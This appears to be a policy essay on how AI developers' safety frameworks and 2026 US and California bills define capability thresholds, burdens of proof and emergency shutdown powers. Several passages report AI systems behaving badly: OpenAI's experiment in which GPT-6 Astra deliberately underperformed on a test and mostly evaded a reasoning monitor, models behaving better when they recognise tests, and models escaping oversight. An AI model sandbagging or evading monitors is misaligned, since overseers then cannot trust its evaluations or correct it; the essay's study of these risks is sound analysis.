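Outsiders could check the new reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automating research. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

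Much of that evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that a model could speed up AI research substantially before it could automate it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

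The risk was probably very low, but Anthropic hadn't shown that it was. The company could therefore have proceeded under a rule that requires the risk to be low, but not under one that requires the developer to demonstrate this. OSHA was in a similar position in 1980, when it lost a court case over a benzene limit that it later managed to justify.

The August report, which covered models up to July 15, raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. According to The Next Web, the company called the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low" in February and "low" in the August report.

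Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment of that claim in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

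The review was fairly light. It relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed during the company's review.

### Low risk without proof of safety

METR's two findings are consistent because one concerns the chance of a catastrophe and the other concerns whether the models are misaligned at all. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and a 1% chance that a severely misaligned model would cause a catastrophe. The combined risk is 0.1%. A trigger that applies only if a catastrophe is likely would not cover this model, but one that applies unless misalignment is confidently ruled out would, because a reviewer who sees a 10% chance of misalignment has not ruled it out.

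The example also shows why a risk that is low because the model's capabilities are weak may not stay low. If a later model is equally likely to be misaligned, but a misaligned version would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk rises to 2%, twenty times as high as before.

A reassuring report is stronger evidence of low risk if the company's methods would probably have detected a high risk. For example, before reading a report, a regulator might think there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. When the risk is low, the methods give a result of "low" 95% of the time. If they would also give that result in 80% of the cases where the risk is high, a reassuring report should reduce the regulator's estimate only to about 9%. If they would make that mistake in just 10% of such cases, the estimate should fall to about 1%.

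The August report combines four narrower claims, none stronger than "unlikely", to conclude that unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". This reasoning can be sound if the four lines of evidence are largely independent, because a misaligned model would then have to escape detection in all of them. It is weaker if they share a flaw, such as models recognising tests and behaving better during them, which the report acknowledges may be more common than Anthropic believes.

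Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can verify such claims at all. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, finds companies' safety statements too general to confirm or disprove. She wants investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would help under probabilistic wording, because a regulator deciding whether a risk is "low" needs to see where the estimate came from, and under absolute wording, because a developer that has to rule something out needs to show which possibilities it examined.

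By November, the choice of wording had become pressing. METR had much more access to internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Under the 2025 wording, a plausible crossing would have triggered the duty, because Anthropic could not have shown that the models were sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to a filing quoted in *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

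## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: when a capability counts as reached

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards when its tests were inconclusive. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have no equivalent rule covering every danger. How they treat a borderline model depends more on how they define each capability level and what they have done in earlier cases.

Meta issued the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on April 7, 2026, and Google issued version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on April 17. OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, although OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise it.

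All three companies decide internally whether a model has reached a capability level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Google leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function", and at Meta the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability as one that could open "unprecedented new pathways". Models that reach High capability need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical capability also need them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

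Each danger has its own definitions. In biology and chemistry, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is High if it can give novices "meaningful assistance" in creating known severe threats. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

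- find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and build working attacks on them, without human intervention
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

These definitions describe what a model can do but don't set a degree of likelihood or a standard of proof. Read literally, they raise the same problem that arose in English child-protection law, where a 30% chance that something is true is not enough to establish it. OpenAI has mostly avoided this problem by acting before it was sure that a capability had been reached.

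### Treating a model as High

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and completes tasks on a computer. OpenAI acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity.

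The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reports four tests of laboratory knowledge in biology. OpenAI compared the scores with "indicative thresholds" based on how well human experts did.

| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
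| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on work | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The third column works like a burden of proof. Astra is trained to refuse some dangerous questions, so OpenAI cannot always tell whether the model knew the answer, and assumes that it did. This assumption moves Astra from below the threshold to above it on the test of hands-on knowledge. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it should be "precautionarily treated as High". Further laboratory trials might change that conclusion.

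Caution seems right, because questions about laboratory work are only a rough guide to whether a novice could do it, as Active Site's trial suggested. But the system card is inconsistent about whether OpenAI has found that Astra can help novices make a weapon. Elsewhere it states that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology, as though the company had established the capability. The safeguards are the same either way.

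OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical level in biology. Astra scored below the threshold on all four of the newer tests for that level, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical. On one, which tests predictions of whether altered viral shells will assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Under Anthropic's old rule, someone would have had to argue that 0.528 was far enough below 0.600. OpenAI said the thresholds for the other three tests were difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

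It is also unclear whether anyone could hold OpenAI to this practice. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's published framework under California's SB 53, and the state can penalise a developer for not following its published framework. The state would have a weaker case over a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, and a weaker one still over a practice that appears in neither document.

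### How Astra became Critical

On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that after a few days of tests it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It tightened its controls immediately. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model "meets" the threshold, which was OpenAI's first Critical rating.

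In the 25 days between the two statements, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known software flaws, but its training data might have included some of those flaws. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

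*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside tester Irregular, is more reserved. It concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true if "fully hardened" means something stronger than "hardened". But OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on the word "hardened", much as the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia depended on "serious".

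The published evidence strongly supported precaution in August. It supported the firm rating in September well, though less completely, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. A regulator who had to justify that rating by clear and convincing evidence might have failed. If OpenAI had waited for its own firm conclusion, Astra's development would have continued for 25 more days under weaker controls.

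### What the rating required

When OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, a commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that it had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level. OpenAI had to work them out in August 2026 with a possibly Critical model already in its research clusters. During development, it:

- encrypted copies of the model and restricted access to them
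- moved Astra's training and tests into isolated environments, and paused work that did not yet meet the new standard
- monitored every use of Astra with tools, and required staff to pause serious suspected violations that they could not dismiss within 30 minutes
- made the model pass alignment tests before internal use, and limited that use at first.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring these duties required added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The rating did not cause all of the delay, because OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its systems after the attack on Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that attack.

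Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist misuse more reliably. On test prompts designed to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and warned other users that its monitors might sometimes stop legitimate work.

### The December test results

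In December the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on AISI's hardest simulated company network. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), the network had no deliberately planted way in, and both models broke into it without human help in every completed run.

| Model | Successful runs |
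|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11; a technical fault stopped a twelfth |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

The run counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. AISI sees the results as a sign of rapid progress in cyber capability since April. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

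The results fit the second part of OpenAI's definition of Critical better than the first, because the models found their own route through a well-protected network from start to finish. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against this network at least 78% of the time. They are weaker evidence about other networks, because every run had the same target. The simulation also had no security staff watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

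AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. The rating concerns capability, so this is no objection to it, but it would be a serious objection under a trigger based on the risk from the released product.

### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google builds its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model should cross an "alert threshold" before it reaches one of these levels, so crossing the threshold indicates that the level may be close.

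The alert threshold is set below the critical level to allow for progress between assessments. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 60 on a test, models improve by four points a month, and Google will not repeat the full assessment for three months. An alert threshold of 48 or lower would give a warning in time. If progress doubled to eight points a month, a model that scores 47 today would not trigger an alert but would reach the critical level in about seven weeks, before the next full assessment.

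AI models' hacking ability has improved fast enough to use up a buffer like this. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December two models had completed its hardest simulated attack.

Google applied the buffer in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found that the model had not reached the critical level for cyberattacks but had passed the alert threshold, so it planned more frequent testing and sped up its work on safeguards. OpenAI's two levels have no such intermediate step, so a company that uses them must either treat a borderline model as High or leave it below the threshold.

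Version 3.1 keeps the alert threshold, but it gives only modest protection because Google describes it as "marginally earlier" than the critical level. The first version of the framework, from 2024, also aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. The current version requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, except for some low-risk releases. Google later reassesses the model if it finds a material improvement that could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.

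When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan, which does not have to include new safeguards. If Google judges that the risks are acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold. That can be reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy. But moving the threshold also cancels the alert, so outsiders would need to see the old threshold, the new one and the reasons for the change to judge it.

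Google must eventually decide whether the assessment "indicates" that the model has reached a capability level. If the assessment indicates that it has not, Google deems the risk acceptable for development and release. The framework has no general default for an assessment that indicates neither.

### Possibility and history in Google's levels

A model reaches the critical level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". As in *Ethyl*, even a small increase in probability can count if the possible harm is large.

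The phrase is ambiguous, however. Suppose a model raises the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, which adds ten expected deaths. The model has arguably reached the level if "severe scale" describes the attack, but ten deaths may be too few if it describes the additional expected harm.

In April Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" for less serious dangers. The tracked level for weapons requires a "material risk" of attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google applies proportionate safeguards at tracked levels but defines alert thresholds only for critical levels.

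By contrast, one of the levels for AI research uses absolute wording. A model reaches it only if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress is substantially faster than in the past as a result. A newly trained model that could double the speed of research would not literally meet this definition until someone had used it to do so. Any warning before then would have to come from the alert threshold.

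Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, which avoids the lead manufacturers' argument that regulators should judge each source of harm separately. Rival models therefore do not affect whether a model has reached a capability level. They can still make a dangerous release easier to justify, because Google may take into account similarly capable public models with few safeguards when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

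### Meta: from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes threat scenarios that could lead to each one, such as a small, low-skilled group learning to carry out complex biological procedures. It then asks how much the model would contribute to each scenario.

Meta's 2025 framework used "uniquely enable" to describe the model's role in an outcome. According to the change log, "substantially contribute" replaced that phrase in April 2026 as the main standard for the high and critical levels. Meta defines a model that uniquely enables an outcome as "an essential controlling factor" in it, while a model that substantially contributes need only be "a material factor".

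The older standard is harder to meet because evaluators must find both that the model helps substantially and that no other tool could replace it. Suppose they think it 70% likely that a model gives substantial help with a scenario and, if it does, 40% likely that no other tool could replace it. Substantial help is then more likely than not, but the chance that both conditions are met is only 28%.

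Competition makes the older standard even harder to meet. If two companies release equally capable models, an attacker can use either, so arguably neither is essential, and both could stay below the threshold while the danger grows. The new standard removes most of this problem. It is close to California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a model to "materially contribute" to the harm.

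Meta also reduced what follows when a model reaches a level.

| Level | Response in 2025 | Response since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with safeguards |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with safeguards |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

The trigger is therefore now easier to meet, and the duty is easier to satisfy. A lower trigger suits a lighter duty, but the company can now release a high-risk model if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

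Meta still uses "uniquely enable" in one part of its critical level. A model is critical if its release could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk for the planned kind of release. The critical level also covers new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot estimate or limit with current methods. This is a much stronger response to unknown odds than Kent's contingency planning.

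The framework leaves open how likely a substantial contribution must be. Its introduction refers to models that "would" substantially contribute, while its table of levels uses "could". The US Supreme Court read "would" as more likely than not in *Stevic*, so a model with a 30% chance of making a substantial contribution fits "could" much better.

Whether a capability counts as reached also depends on what the model is compared with. Meta includes only outcomes that people cannot already bring about without general-purpose AI. Yet it defines an uplift study as one in which the control group may use "existing AI models". If a new model is as dangerous as the best existing one, such a study would show no uplift, though both models might help an attacker far more than a search engine would.

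### Models that might hide their abilities

Google and Meta both use stricter wording for models that might escape human oversight. A model reaches one of Google's tracked levels when its abilities mean that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". In its advanced tests for loss of control, Meta counts the capability as reached if a model can evade monitoring, or if Meta cannot rule out "with reasonable confidence" that it can.

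Shifting the burden of proof makes sense here because a model that can evade its monitors might also deliberately do badly on a test. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors.

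These experiments show what Astra can do when told to, not that it has deceived its testers on its own initiative. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to deceive its testers. That limitation weakens findings that a model is below a capability level, including OpenAI's finding that Astra is not High in AI self-improvement. A high score is more trustworthy because a model cannot easily fake a working attack.

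### Fixed scores

"Meaningful", "substantial" and "material" all need interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three companies, admits that "significant" uplift leaves room for judgement. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 set numerical limits instead. A system was acceptable for release only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons and lied less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether models are honest under pressure.

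Anyone with the test results can check limits like these. But the limits only cover how often a model refuses or lies, and a low rate of dangerous answers means little unless we also know how useful those answers are. An attacker can also get past a low rate by rewording the question many times. If each version has an independent 4% chance of getting an answer, an attacker who tries 20 versions has a 56% chance of getting at least one.

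A numerical limit also needs a standard of proof. If a model answers eight of 200 restricted questions, its measured rate is 4%, which is below the limit. But its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, so the developer has not shown with much confidence that the model complies.

Meta now combines numerical thresholds with judgement. In cybersecurity, it begins with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category, Meta gives it harder tests. Allowing ten attempts makes this threshold easier to reach, since a model that succeeds in only 13% of its individual attempts at a challenge has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

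Until the harder tests are complete, Meta provisionally rates the model as high risk and does not proceed with the planned release. This puts OpenAI's practice in writing and is stricter in one respect, since OpenAI releases models it treats as High once their safeguards are ready. Meta's rule covers only cybersecurity, however, and the final rating depends on "reliable and consistent success" in realistic attacks. One example of such success is completing a single difficult network challenge within ten attempts without setting off an alarm, so a model that managed this once in ten tries would match the example, though few people would call it reliable.

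### One inconclusive result under four frameworks

The inconclusive trial with forty volunteers shows how much these differences matter. The table assumes the developer has no other evidence about the model.

| Framework | Wording to apply | Has the model reached the level? | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model can give novices "meaningful assistance" | Not established, but OpenAI would probably treat it as High | Apply safeguards before release |
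| Google DeepMind | Uplift causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not established, but the model may have crossed the alert threshold | Assess it further, then add safeguards or move the alert threshold |
| Meta | The model "could substantially contribute" to a threat scenario | Arguably yes, because "could" requires only a possibility | Test further; if it rates the model high, release it only with validated safeguards |
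| xAI (2025) | The system answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions | The trial does not answer this | Measure how often the system answers, and release it if the rate is low enough |

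## Emergency powers in the 2026 US proposals

Under the company frameworks, the developer decides whether its own model is too dangerous to continue with. In the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress and California officials proposed letting the government stop a model against its developer's wishes. None had become law by early December.

Stopping a model is the most burdensome duty a trigger can impose, but the proposals mostly set the conditions for such an order using words about timing, such as "emergency" and "immediate", and say little about how likely the harm must be. Courts have interpreted a similar word, "imminent", in disputes over pesticides and drugs.

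### "Imminent" in pesticide law

US pesticide law gives the EPA three ways to take a product off the market. The ordinary way is to cancel its registration, which can take years if the manufacturer asks for a hearing. If the pesticide is an "imminent hazard", the agency can suspend it in the meantime, after a shorter hearing. In an emergency it can suspend the pesticide first and hold the hearing afterwards.

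In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), campaigners challenged the agency's refusal to suspend the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin. The D.C. Circuit warned against restricting "imminent hazard" to a crisis. The judges said it was enough if there was a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced" during the year or two the ordinary process would take. The EPA suspended both in 1974.

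A federal judge in Michigan adapted this test in *Dow Chemical v. Blum* (1979). The EPA had used its emergency power to suspend the weedkiller 2,4,5-T after a study linked spraying in Oregon's forests to miscarriages. The judge asked whether serious harm was substantially likely during the three or four months a suspension hearing would take. He said he would not have ordered the suspension on the EPA's evidence, but he let it stand because the law did not allow him to substitute his judgement for the agency's.

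In both cases, "imminent" depended on how long the skipped procedure would have taken. Suppose a model has a steady 2% chance each month of contributing to a catastrophe. The chance is about 6% over three months and 38% over two years, so the same model is more likely to count as an imminent hazard if the regulator's ordinary procedure is slow. Neither court put a number on "substantial likelihood", so it is unclear whether 6% or even 38% would be enough.

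The manufacturer also bore most of the burden of proof. Under the EPA's rules, the party seeking a suspension had to present an initial case, but the manufacturer then had to persuade the agency that the pesticide should stay on sale. The D.C. Circuit accepted this arrangement in 1976, when it upheld the suspension of most uses of heptachlor and chlordane, two insecticides that caused tumours in laboratory animals.

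In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated soil, the US Supreme Court said that an "imminent" danger under the hazardous waste law must be a threat that exists now, though its effects may come later. If a court read an AI law this way, the theft of a dangerous model's weights could be an imminent danger even if the thieves were a year away from an attack.

### Phenformin

Phenformin was a diabetes drug that could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. US drug law allows the health secretary to suspend approval of a drug immediately if it is an "imminent hazard to the public health", and requires a quick hearing afterwards. Joseph Califano, the health secretary at the time, used this power against phenformin in July 1977, when the FDA had already begun the ordinary process of withdrawing it.

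Califano considered five questions:

- how severe the harm could be before the ordinary process ended
- how likely that harm was
- what would happen to current patients if they suddenly lost the drug
- how likely the ordinary process was to end in withdrawal
- whether some other measure would protect the public.

Doctors who prescribed phenformin sued, but in *Forsham v. Califano* a federal judge let the order stand.

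Califano gave doctors and patients 90 days to move to other treatments before the order took full effect, because diabetics who stopped suddenly could also come to harm. An official who shuts down an AI model would face the same problem if hospitals or power companies relied on it, and would have to decide whether it was safe to give them time to switch.

The likelihood of harm was easier to establish for phenformin than it would be for most AI models. Lactic acidosis was rare, but hundreds of thousands of people took the drug. If one in 1,000 users died each year, about 300 of 300,000 users would die annually, so somebody was almost certain to die while the ordinary process continued. An official considering a frontier model might instead face a 5% chance of an attack that kills 6,000 people. The expected number of deaths is also 300, but a court that required a "substantial likelihood"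 of serious harm could uphold the order against the drug and strike down the one against the model.

### How often officials use these powers

Califano's order appears to be the only time a health secretary has suspended a drug in this way. The EPA used its emergency power against 2,4,5-T in 1979, ethylene dibromide in 1983 and dinoseb in 1986. In August 2024, it suspended DCPA, a weedkiller that can disrupt the thyroid hormones of unborn babies, and described this as its first such action in almost 40 years.

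Manufacturers often withdraw a product when a regulator threatens to act, so the small number of orders does not show that the powers have little effect. The DCPA case suggests that orders are also rare because regulators can wait years for the evidence they need. The EPA asked the manufacturer for more safety data in 2013 and did not receive the crucial thyroid study until 2022. An AI law with an emergency power would therefore also need a low threshold for requiring tests, like the one in the Toxic Substances Control Act.

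### Who acts first in the federal proposals

The federal proposals differ most on whether an official needs a judge's approval to stop a model. A bipartisan House bill from July, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, gives the decision to an official. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the targets as systems "deemed capable of causing" catastrophic harm. If capability alone is enough, the department could shut down a well-guarded model that is unlikely to hurt anyone.

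Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September, Senate negotiators were also working on a bill to let the federal government block unsafe models. The bill would have overridden state AI laws.

Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to a judge before blocking a model. Politico obtained a confidential copy in October, and only press reports of it are public. The government could block a model that threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. These criteria resemble SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

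The procedure has three steps:

1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically assess the developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay them if this does not compromise their independence.
2. An evaluator who finds such a risk must report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department presents the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who decides whether to stop the release.

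No other federal body could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

The press accounts leave the required likelihood unclear. Politico's report refers to an "imminent" catastrophic risk, while TechSpot writes of models that "could cause" the harm. A model with a 10% chance of enabling a catastrophe over the next five years fits TechSpot's wording much better than Politico's.

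The accounts do not give a standard of proof either. If the final bill didn't set one, a judge might use the usual test for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until a case is decided. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), it applied the usual test to a federal labour agency's request because Congress had not clearly told courts to use another. A judge who followed these cases could refuse to stop a model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. To prevent this, Congress would have to write a lower test into the law.

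### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement promises "due process" but does not specify a standard of proof or a route to court.

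The Commerce Secretary would issue the emergency orders. The Secretary could also block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release, so they could see a danger well before the public did.

A developer could presumably challenge an emergency order under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies, unless the bill said otherwise. The court would then ask mainly whether the Secretary had acted reasonably. That standard would matter a great deal in a case like *Dow*, where the judge upheld an order that he would not have issued himself. If he had made the first decision, as a judge would under Anthropic's draft, the product would have stayed on sale.

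"Serious" presumably describes the size of the harm and "immediate" its timing, so only "danger" is left to express likelihood. After *Ethyl*, a court could accept a fairly low likelihood if the possible harm was very great. "Immediate" may be harder to satisfy. If it means that harm must be days away, the Secretary could not stop a model that would help someone make a pathogen over several months. If courts read it as they read "imminent" in the pesticide cases, the Secretary could probably stop such a model.

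Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of those before Congress, but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, while the emergency power would apply almost immediately. If the evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary would at first have the most drastic power but little independent evidence to guide its use.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and near misses

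Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced as H.R. 9925, would also give the government power to block dangerous models. It relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August for new language on containing models.

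A revised version from November would add civil penalties for near misses and require reports of more kinds of incidents, including deception by models, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The summary doesn't specify whether the penalties are for the near misses themselves or for failing to report them.

Suppose a model breaks out of a test environment, and the company's firewall stops it before it reaches anyone else. A law that penalises the near miss gives the developer a reason to classify it as a harmless glitch. Penalising only the failure to report would make reporting the safer choice, and would fit better with GovAI's recommendation to give legal protection to companies that report early.

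In a near miss, too, the developer's logs may answer the easy question of whether the model escaped, but someone must still judge how close it came to causing harm, which is harder. Requiring developers to report any escape would avoid that judgement, but a penalty would be harder to justify without it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so the government would not need to find an emergency to keep a model off the market. If the evidence was inconclusive, a release would presumably have to wait under MONITOR, whereas it would go ahead under Anthropic's draft.

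### California's recommendations and bills

On November 18, California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations for strengthening the state's AI laws, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says the recommendations would let the state order "an immediate shutdown in an emergency" and require developers to prepare shutdown procedures and have them verified. It does not define an emergency, set a standard of proof or mention court review.

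Bureau of AI argues that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" both call for judgement and do not specify what evidence would satisfy them. That is true, but a precise list may not include the next dangerous event. Legislators could give examples, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and still let officials act on comparable dangers.

AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, would give the Office of Emergency Services the shutdown power. Bauer-Kahan's office says the agency could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. The bill would extend the term "critical safety incident" to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

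This trigger looks easier to prove than a forecast of catastrophe. The Office of Emergency Services would first have to show that an incident had occurred, which the developer's own report would often establish. But the trigger may not cover a danger that has not yet caused an incident. If a state evaluator found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but nobody had misused it, the office might not be able to issue an order to "contain" an incident. However, AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials could halt a model's training in an emergency, which suggests a broader power.

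The bill would also lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Its strongest duties would apply only to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development.

SB 27, introduced the same day by Senator Josh Becker, relies on standing limits. Mowshowitz describes caps on the share of computing power that companies may devote to AI research, minimum spending on safety, and a delay before companies may use new models for that research. The state could also limit how fast or how far capabilities advance. These limits address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

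A standing limit does not require officials to prove that a particular model is dangerous. This avoids acting too late, but it will slow some harmless research. Mowshowitz accepts this tradeoff and supports both bills, though a year earlier he would not have endorsed something like SB 27, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he believes recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Someone who expects it in 2040 has much less reason to accept slowing harmless research.

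### The proposals compared

"Not specified" in the table means that the public summaries and press reports do not give the detail. The texts of AB 1 and SB 27 are also public, and legislators may amend both bills.

| Proposal | What is public | Trigger | Standard of proof | Who decides | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Press reports | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not specified | Federal judge, on evidence from the Commerce Department | Before any order |
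| SAFE AI Act | Outline and discussion draft | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not specified | Commerce Secretary | "Due process"; route not specified |
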